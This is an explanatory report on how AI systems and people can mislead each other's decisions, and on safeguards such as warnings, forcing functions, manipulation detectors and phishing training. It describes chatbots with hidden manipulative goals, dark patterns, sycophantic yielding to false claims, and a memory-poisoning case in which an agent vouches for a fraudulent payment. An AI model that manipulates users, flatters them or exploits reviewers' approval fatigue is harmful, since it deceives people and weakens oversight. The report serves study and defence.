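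The agents bargained only with each other, and nobody had manipulated the employees. The people who got worse deals had nothing to compare them with. Second-hand goods have no fixed price, so a low one can look reasonable. Some people may have sensed a difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but a split like that could easily occur by chance. They were also judging small sums in deals that might never take place, and people might examine the price of a house more carefully.

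Anthropic could measure the losses only because it sold the same items several times. In an ordinary market, someone whose agent got $38 for a broken folding bicycle would never find out that a better agent could have got $65 from the same buyer.

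## Tests of whether models share or can predict human biases

An attacker may also be able to exploit biases that an AI system shares with people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some of these biases to the human writing in a model's training data. Later training can add or remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one study in which human-like errors in early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which training a model to follow instructions introduced new biases.

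Models' training data also includes accounts of the famous experiments. A model that gives the typical human answer to the disease problem may be biased or may just be repeating a well-known result, so tests with less familiar problems are more informative.

### Anchoring, framing and longer reasoning

Kraishan gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a plain version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might act as an anchor. The model chose from a scale of options, and its score was

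*s* = *k*(μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>C</sub>)/(*n* − 1)

where μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>C</sub> are the average options chosen with and without the feature, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people show.

| Bias | Average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
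| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.07 | No |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 | No |

The anchoring score equals a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Anchoring was the only bias that moved the models' choices in the same direction as humans'. Framing changed their choices more than anchoring did, but in the opposite direction from humans'. Loss aversion had the largest score but wasn't statistically significant, because the five decisions that tested it gave very different results.

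Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have overcorrected them. A reversed bias doesn't protect a model from attackers, who can use the opposite wording once they know which way the model leans. Testers who check only for human errors could also miss the bias. But these models are now about a year old or more, and earlier studies of other models found framing effects in the same direction as in humans.

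In Kraishan's tests, models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. However, the tests covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, whatever limit Kraishan set, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any decision.

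### Yielding to an objection

Models may also change an answer because a user objects to it. Huang and Zhang tested this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) on 11 newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They replayed conversations in which the model had judged a moral question, added one line from the user and asked for the answer again. They compared this answer with the one from the same conversation without the added line.

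Models that often changed their verdicts in response to one kind of objection were often less affected by another. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering a view. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings by susceptibility to each kind of objection were almost unrelated. Neither kind had much effect on Opus 5.

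Averages also hid how easily users could sway models that were unsure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 26 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten questions where its answers had varied most. A second opinion would be most useful in these cases. Low average scores therefore need careful interpretation. For example, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) compares Opus 5.5's score of 1.60 out of 10 in Anthropic's sycophancy audit with 1.77 for Opus 5.

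A single objection is also a mild test. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a model play a mistaken user who kept disagreeing for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four models ended up endorsing the user's false assumption or stereotype.

| Model | False assumption: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
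| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the replies, including its own, and agreed with a human grader on 88 of 100 turns. Few real users would object 24 times, but an attacker's program could. In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed turns where the reply gave in. Researchers have also found that social persuasion can affect whether a model follows its rules.

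### Models that grade other models

Developers often have one model grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists studies in which model graders showed human-like biases: they gave more credit to a source labelled as an expert, moved their scores towards a reference score and followed the supposed opinions of their peers. Appeals to authority raised scores even when researchers had instructed the grader to resist them.

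In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) checked which of these weaknesses remain. Their graders chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers had changed something that shouldn't matter. Graders sometimes reverse a verdict even when nothing has changed, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which that happens. A grader that reverses 10 verdicts in 100 after a change, and 4 in 100 when given the same prompt twice, scores 6.

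The order of the answers used to be the best-known problem. Swapping the two answers gave scores of 37 and 21 for two graders from 2024, but at most 6 for five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer graders marked them down, which is an error when the padded answer is better. The effects of emotional tone and citations have not weakened. The newer graders tended to reject an answer that cited a source, but this may have been good judgement, because the citations were invented and some were implausible.

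These improvements don't extend to every grader. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that order still affected many models that grade images as well as text, and that length had a larger effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the effect of length varied between model families, so a correction designed for one company's grader may not suit another's.

Cheaper graders can also reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models that return only a probability for each option, at about one thirty-seventh of the cost of an ordinary 2026 grader. All eight were sensitive to order. Two were adapted versions of the model Qwen3.8-27B. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, these two scored 26 and 27, compared with only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

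### Biases in people talking to a chatbot

A model may also be able to predict when people will make errors. To test this, Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, first measured errors in 1,648 people, who each made one decision while talking to a chatbot. Some began with simple yes-or-no questions, for example about music. Others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings, work out each figure from the previous one, and memorise the results.

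Of these people, 548 faced a framing problem. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two percentages. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.8 is large, and the maximum is about 3.14. The last two columns show GPT-4.1's answers when Pilli and Nallur told it to act as each participant. A dagger marks a statistically significant effect.

| Framing problem | People, simple talk | People, demanding talk | GPT-4.1, simple talk | GPT-4.1, demanding talk |
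|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost in a tunnel accident | 0.21 | 0.73† | 1.77† | 2.45† |
| Distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65† | 0.24 |
| Public transport with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57† | 2.22† | 1.98† |

Two of the three framing effects were significant in people, but only after the demanding conversation. Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort made people more susceptible to framing. That is plausible, but their uncertainty ranges are about half as wide as they should be for groups of about 44 people. With the usual formula, neither effect increased significantly (*z* is about 1.7 and 1.1; the threshold is 1.96).

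The other 1,100 people took part in a test of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. Pilli and Nallur (2026) analyse the same people in more detail in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. The table shows how many chose an option when it was the current arrangement and when it would have been a change.

| Option | Simple talk: current | Simple talk: a change | Demanding talk: current | Demanding talk: a change |
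|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60% of a road-safety budget on cars | 51% | 14% | 47% | 16% |
| Hold a moderate-risk investment | 74% | 22% | 80% | 21% |
| Work at College A | 70% | 53% | 71% | 57% |

The demanding conversation made little difference here, so tiring people out doesn't strengthen every bias. Pilli and Nallur report no status quo bias for the investment, although their counts show the largest effect of the three decisions there. Their measure compares the share who kept the moderate investment with the share who kept the risky one (74 and 78 per cent after the simple conversation). Those shares can be equal even if nearly everyone keeps what they have. Unless the published table is mislabelled, the bias appeared in all three decisions.

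### Predicting one person and predicting a crowd

Pilli and Nallur then gave GPT-4.1 each person's age, sex and other details, along with the conversation up to the decision, and had it predict the choice. It was right 48 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the problem, and did best on the investment (76 per cent) and the budget (72 per cent). Simply predicting that people would keep the current arrangement, or choose the more popular option where there wasn't one, would have matched both of those results.

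The model also seems to have learned little from what people said. When the researchers replaced people's replies with random text, its accuracy hardly changed. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models could predict what people tend to do, but not what a particular person was likely to do.

Even the group patterns were only roughly right. Where framing had a clear effect on people, its effect on GPT-4.1's answers was more than three times as large. By the researchers' count, GPT-4.1 reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in 9 of 12 conditions, while the newer GPT-5 did so in only 4. Half of those conditions concern status quo bias, and if the researchers measured it the same way in models as in people, the results are hard to interpret. A model that always chose College A, whatever the current job, would appear to have a very large status quo bias.

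Better predictions would help both defenders and attackers. A banking assistant that predicted when a customer was likely to be swayed could describe a loan in two equivalent ways, or suggest waiting until tomorrow to decide. A dishonest one could use the same prediction to choose the more effective wording and make its offer at the end of a tiring conversation. Pilli and Nallur point out that such influence may not require detailed personal data.

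For now, attackers who send messages in bulk probably gain more from knowing how people generally behave than from predicting what each person will do. Defenders can use the same knowledge without profiling anyone, for example by giving every customer both descriptions of the loan.

### Simulated decision-makers and victims

Experiments on people are slow, and testing manipulation on them can do harm, so researchers often use models to simulate human participants. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with both human and simulated participants. In the human experiment, 162 people who reported medical training answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis, and could then revise their answers.

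The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but in 2.81 per cent of cases someone replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers attribute these changes partly to wording that encouraged biases such as deference to authority. But people who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3 per cent of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6 per cent when it was right, so some of the harm came from bad advice. Nobody reconsidered without reading an analysis, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers anyway.

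To isolate the effect of wording, the team gave several models the same facts to present. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played two readers, one instructed to reason by probability and the other to show human biases. The two readers disagreed on 1.1 per cent of questions when GPT-5.1 had presented the facts, and on 14.6 per cent when a small Llama model had. This method may be useful for comparing how models write, but it can't show how many doctors a model would mislead, because the researchers told the second reader to be biased and say they weren't trying to reproduce human decisions.

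In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) used a model to play the victim of a malicious assistant. The simulated users accepted the assistant's recommendation in 36 per cent of scenarios after an extra exchange, compared with 15 per cent without one. The study shows that a model can produce manipulative conversations on request, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people would give in.

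A simulated victim has no money to lose, no friend to consult and no reason to be suspicious beyond what its instructions supply. If its training made it agreeable, it may give in when a person would end the conversation, as the 25-turn arguments suggest. It may also resist a clumsy approach that would work on someone frightened or lonely. When the same model plays both sides, the simulated victim may respond to whatever the model associates with persuasion. The status quo and framing experiments suggest that we can't assume models respond as people do, so it would help to check a sample of the results against real people.

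Simulations and benchmarks are better suited to measuring how a model behaves. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, uses 660 prompts to test for "dark patterns", manipulative designs familiar from websites. Its six categories include favouring the developer's own products, encouraging attachment to the chatbot, and quietly changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rewritten. It measures how often a model behaves in these ways, not how the behaviour affects people. Language models grade the replies, so the results depend partly on the graders' biases.

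### A model as a check on people

Many organisations would like a model to catch what tired or hurried staff miss. A model doesn't get bored, and it may discount padding that would impress a person. But it helps most when it fails on different cases from the people it is checking, and there is evidence that its failures overlap with theirs. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model graders. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) adds that graders in the same experiment overlooked misinformation.

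Using a second model may not solve the problem. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, largely the same prompts misled the cheap graders and the ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.95. Some of those prompts may have been hard, or the rewriting may have made a good answer worse. Only human judgements of the same prompts could show which. Either way, agreement between two such graders is weaker evidence than it seems.

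Correcting the model's biases is also unreliable, since instructions to avoid bias improved some judgements and worsened others in *CogBias* (2026). Knowing a model's average accuracy is not enough either. A bank that wants a model to screen payment requests should test it on requests that have already fooled its staff, because a model that approves those too adds little protection, even if it does well on the rest.

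## Trials of warnings, training and other safeguards

A model that checks people's work may miss the same errors they do, so organisations also try to make people harder to mislead. Researchers have tested safeguards ranging from a label that takes a second to read to compulsory yearly courses. The more demanding ones haven't reliably worked better. Most trials measured the effect only once, during the session or straight after it, so they show little about how long any protection lasts.

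### Labels and advance warnings

The simplest safeguard is a label stating that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some saw a label stating that an expert AI had written it, others saw one stating that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95 per cent of those shown a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on people's opinions, their view of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

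Ignoring such a label may be reasonable, because knowing that an AI wrote an argument doesn't show whether the argument is sound. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which even the word "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce an AI's influence, although a label that reveals a commercial interest should be more useful. Similarly, disclosing the bank's interest failed to protect investors in the index-fund experiment.

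Warning people about what an AI might do has worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may select information to favour one side. Across two experiments, the notice reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval, 37 to 60). Adding a statement of which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

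In absolute terms, the benefit was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The percentage is also less certain than its interval suggests. The model nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. Some of the change that Orchinik and Rand used as their baseline may therefore not have come from persuasion. This doesn't affect the comparison between people who saw the notice and people who didn't, because the researchers assigned them at random.

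The notice had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. But every model in these experiments was used to persuade, so the results don't establish whether the notice also makes people discount honest advice. The conspiracy experiments are somewhat reassuring, because disclosing the AI's aim in advance weakened its corrections only slightly, if at all.

The wording of a warning can matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute used three medical experiments to test whether warnings stop people from adopting an AI's biases. One experiment described the AI's error rate either as its accuracy or as its risk of error, and emphasising the risk gave more protection. A designer can use this framing effect to make people more careful, although an honest designer would probably give both figures.

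### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that points to the manipulative sentence, which an advance warning can't do. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, for example to steer the person towards risky investments.

After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags under its replies naming the kind of pressure it was using. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the hidden goal it might serve. People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less.

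No real product could copy this directly, because the warnings came from the manipulative chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and goal to use, and the interface displayed the plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried a detector that read only the conversation. Its agreement with human judges was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the two judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78 per cent is therefore better seen as what a near-perfect detector might achieve. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just seen what the chatbot was trying to make them believe.

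Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a working detector, though on cruder manipulation. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot was scripted to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human memories, introduce an unrequested topic or encourage something harmful. A second AI read each exchange and appeared on screen as a cartoon dog, which barked when it detected possible manipulation and asked the user to think again. Some people could dismiss this request, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups had only a briefing beforehand, and one group's briefing included writing a manipulative message.

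| Safeguard | Manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no safeguard, but it may not be the best of the four. With 30 people in each group, its 6-point lead over the plain briefing has a margin of error of about 10 points.

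The warning made one clear mistake less common. Half of the people without a safeguard chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissable warning. Many of the other suggestions were not obviously bad, and a compliment beforehand doesn't make a sensible suggestion worse, so some of the reduction may reflect people rejecting good advice.

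People could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a scripted message, and no safeguard significantly increased flagging. The dismissable warning apparently changed choices without making people better at identifying manipulation. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor way to test a safeguard.

### Explanations attached to advice

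Developers often have an AI explain its advice so that people can check it. An explanation can help if it is easy to check, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites a finding that explanations lead users to overestimate a model's accuracy.

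AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a trial in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: first alone, then with an AI's rating, and then with the rating plus a heat map of the areas that influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the ratings by one category, and the radiologists often followed the false ratings. Because they read the scans in that order, the effect of the heat maps is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

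### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to delay the advice. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, did much to extend the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A quarter of the simulated AI's suggestions were wrong.

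Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the forcing groups, one had to answer first and could then revise, another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click to see it.

| Outcome | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
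| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Overall, people did no better with forcing than with immediate advice. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the table implies that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and about 72 per cent with immediate advice. Forcing therefore seems to have made people less likely to follow good advice too. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so this experiment can't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

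Later trials suggest that people do not hold very firmly to an early commitment. The analysts in the coin-flip trial usually gave up their first position when the agent disagreed. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates before seeing an AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible rather than biased, as it would be with an equally accurate colleague, but it is an error if the AI is less accurate than the person. Moving further only because of time pressure is also an error.

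Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors do better giving their own diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's. The trial used 70 doctors and a specially instructed GPT-4. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's view and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so following it was usually a good idea. A trial with a less accurate AI might well favour doctors giving their own diagnosis first.

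The trial also showed that the AI could anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 per cent when the AI did. Anyone who wants two independent opinions should therefore keep each source from seeing the other's answer until both have answered.

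Everett and colleagues' system came closer to arguing the other side than the barking dog did. It compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised each suggestion. An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement in doctors' scores, which suggests that the added structure helped. But no group in the new trial used the system without the criticism, so the criticism's contribution is uncertain.

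Asking people questions about an AI's work has been less successful. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some containing planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

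People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group. No kind of question was clearly better than none. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise, so the trial only weakly supports using it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI.

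### Training by advance exposure

An organisation can train people beforehand instead of interrupting each decision. Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise real attempts. In the game *Bad News*, for instance, players play someone who produces misinformation.

In an analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this training improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, training made people better at recognising emotional manipulation, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and other fixed content. A chatbot can change its approach when someone objects, so the benefit may be smaller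 in conversation. The briefings in the Paris experiment are an early test, and their reduction of about 12 points just missed statistical significance.

### Anti-phishing training at work

Workplace anti-phishing training has had much longer trials in realistic conditions. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, with ten email campaigns over eight months and more than 19,500 employees.

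Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that the training pages reduced phishing failures by just 1.7 per cent. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports no significant relationship between recently completing the compulsory annual course and falling for the phishing emails.

SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least one harmful link by the end, and that click rates hadn't improved over time. Even a low failure rate per email can produce a total this high. If each email independently had an 8 per cent chance of fooling each person, ten emails would fool about 57 per cent of people at least once.

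The result may partly reflect how little training people received. HR Dive reports that about three-quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. The trial is strong evidence about training as employers usually deliver it, but weaker evidence about what a course could achieve if people paid attention.

Such training may even do harm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), researchers showed a voluntary training page to half of the employees who clicked on a phishing email. Of those shown the page, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of the others. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) identifies overconfidence as a possible side effect of training. It also found that delaying the lesson until people were less busy worked as well as giving it immediately, and that rewards didn't help.

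### The CIA+TA tests

In an experiment with 151 people, a three-minute lesson called "Think First, Verify Always" improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points, according to *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025). The paper only summarises the experiment and reports no later measurement, so the gain may have been brief.

Aydin also turned the lesson's principles into instructions for AI models and ran 12,180 trials on seven of them. To measure the effect, the paper defines a mitigation coefficient:

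η = 1 − (attack success rate with the safeguard) / (attack success rate without it)

If a safeguard cuts an attack's success rate from 40 to 10 per cent, η is 0.75. If the rate rises from 40 to 94 per cent, η is −1.35. A rise from 2 to 4.7 per cent also gives −1.35, so the coefficient means little without the original rate.

The paper reports that the effects of identical defences ranged from a 96 per cent reduction in vulnerability (η = 0.96) to a 135 per cent increase (η = −1.35), but these extremes come from different weaknesses. The reduction was for emotional or selective framing that changes a model's recommendation, and the increase was for false claims planted in the text it reads. For planted claims, the coefficient ran from 0 to −1.35, so the instructions to verify information didn't help any model and made some more vulnerable. The framing results are better evidence that the same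 instructions can have opposite effects, since some models improved greatly and others got worse.

The median results are more useful than the extremes. In the typical model, the instructions eliminated one of the seven weaknesses (adopting an unsuitable role) and reduced another (being overwhelmed by information) by two-thirds. They made planted claims more effective, with a median of −0.32, and had almost no effect on the other four weaknesses. The large number of trials doesn't show why the models differed, because there were only seven models and they differed in more than their architecture. Aydin's advice to test a defence on the model that will use it is still sensible.

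### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Evidence | Time needed | Effect on justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-authorship label | One large experiment found no protection | Seconds | None found |
| Advance warning | Two large experiments found moderate protection | Under a minute | No clear loss of general trust; effect on honest advice unknown |
| Warning during the chat | Two promising experiments, one with an unrealistically good detector | Seconds per alert | Effect on honest advice unknown |
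| Explanation | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | Varies with length | Can increase unjustified trust |
| Decision before advice | Mixed | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per medical case | Probably loses some good advice |
| Advance exposure | Many experiments, mostly on fixed content | Minutes | No general distrust found |
| Anti-phishing training | Long workplace trials found little or no benefit | A minute or less for most people | Unknown |

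A short advance warning currently gives the most benefit for the effort, because it takes almost no effort and has worked in two large experiments. It may become less effective with repeated use, since people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is worth the extra minute mainly when the AI is no more accurate than the person, or when an organisation needs a record of the reviewer's independent judgement.

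Warnings during the chat may prove more effective, but they depend on a good detector. With the dismissable warnings, the Paris detector caught about 87 per cent of the scripted manipulation and wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the other turns. More than a third of the chatbot's replies in that experiment were manipulative. If only one reply in 1,000 were, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 260 false alarms for every correct one. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, and those who didn't would mostly be doubting honest replies.

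## Security design that expects people to err

Many people remain open to persuasion even after warnings and training, so a careful designer assumes that someone will eventually approve the wrong thing and limits the resulting damage. People working in computer security reached this view long before language models existed, largely because of problems with passwords.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One, psychological acceptability, calls for interfaces easy enough that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". Three more apply directly to AI systems. Least privilege gives each user or program only the access its job requires. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless someone has granted it. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people, so that "no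 single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open the lock.

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged the habit of blaming users, drawing on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews about passwords. People had more passwords than they could remember and had to keep changing them, so they wrote them down or picked simple ones. Security departments saw this as carelessness, but they had told users little about the threats and set rules that interfered with their work. A security rule may itself be the reason many people break it.

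Cranor (2008) offered a procedure for such problems in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. The designer lists every point at which security depends on a person, and asks whether software or a safe default could do the job instead. For the tasks that remain, the designer works out how people might fail and tries to help them. Someone may overlook a warning, misunderstand it, disbelieve it or be unable to act on it, and an attacker may hide or imitate it. Labels, warnings and training come last, because the designer should first ask whether a person needs to make the decision at all.

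### Sign-in that a fake website can't capture

A phishing page copies a familiar website to trick visitors into typing their passwords. A visitor's main protection is noticing that the address is wrong. Passkeys and hardware security keys remove the need for the visitor to check the address.

1. When someone registers with a website, their device creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
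2. At each sign-in, the website sends a random number. The browser passes this to the device, along with the address of the website it is really connected to.
3. The device signs the number and the address with the private key it made for that website, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

The device has no key that matches a copy of the website at another address, so it signs nothing there, even if the visitor is completely fooled. In 2022 the internet company Cloudflare reported that three of its employees had typed their passwords into a fake sign-in page, but the attackers couldn't get in because the accounts also required a hardware key.

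This works because a computer can compare two web addresses exactly. It can't check in the same way whether a payment is wise, and an attacker can still persuade someone who has signed in to send money. So designers of AI systems need to separate questions with exact answers from those that call for judgement. Software can check whether a bank account is already on file, or whether a document is in the folder an AI may use, however persuasive the request is.

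### OWASP's entry on misplaced trust

Many AI products instead ask a person to approve what the system proposes. Security specialists now treat that approval as a target for attackers. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" as entry nine in its top ten for AI agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes in *Agentic Security* how attackers exploit "user over-trust in agent outputs" through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations, so that people approve unsafe or fraudulent actions.

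In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants a false entry in an AI assistant's memory. The assistant relies on that entry when it checks a supplier payment, then tells a finance worker that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. The worker approves the fraudulent payment.

The example seems to be hypothetical. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, presents the ten risks as lessons from real incidents. It names an incident for six of the risks, but not for this one. The experiments on deference make the risk credible, but the entry doesn't indicate how often it happens.

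Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's recommendations for this entry, which include tamper-proof records, a preview that can't change anything, a plain-language risk summary not written by the model, confirmation prompts, red borders around risky advice and periodic reminders of the agent's limits. The last three all use up the reviewer's attention. In a separate list of threats to agents, OWASP warns that attackers may overwhelm the people who oversee the agents, and recommends automating low-risk decisions and keeping people for high-risk ones.

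### How often people approve

People learn to ignore warnings that they see often, which psychologists call habituation. Teaching slides from the University of Minnesota also describe a "wicked environment", in which nobody can tell when a decision was bad. A person who wrongly approves a request may see nothing go wrong for months, and so has no reason to read the next one more carefully.

People don't ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through between a tenth and a third of most kinds, but 70 per cent of Google Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and setting evidently have a strong effect on whether people heed it.

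Coding agents provide the best recent figures because they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed approval fatigue to the constant clicking.

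A high approval rate doesn't prove anyone is careless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they can be critical when a decision seems to matter. But people also reject plans because they want something different, so the gap between 3 and 39 per cent doesn't measure attention alone.

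Measuring attention directly requires inserting a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

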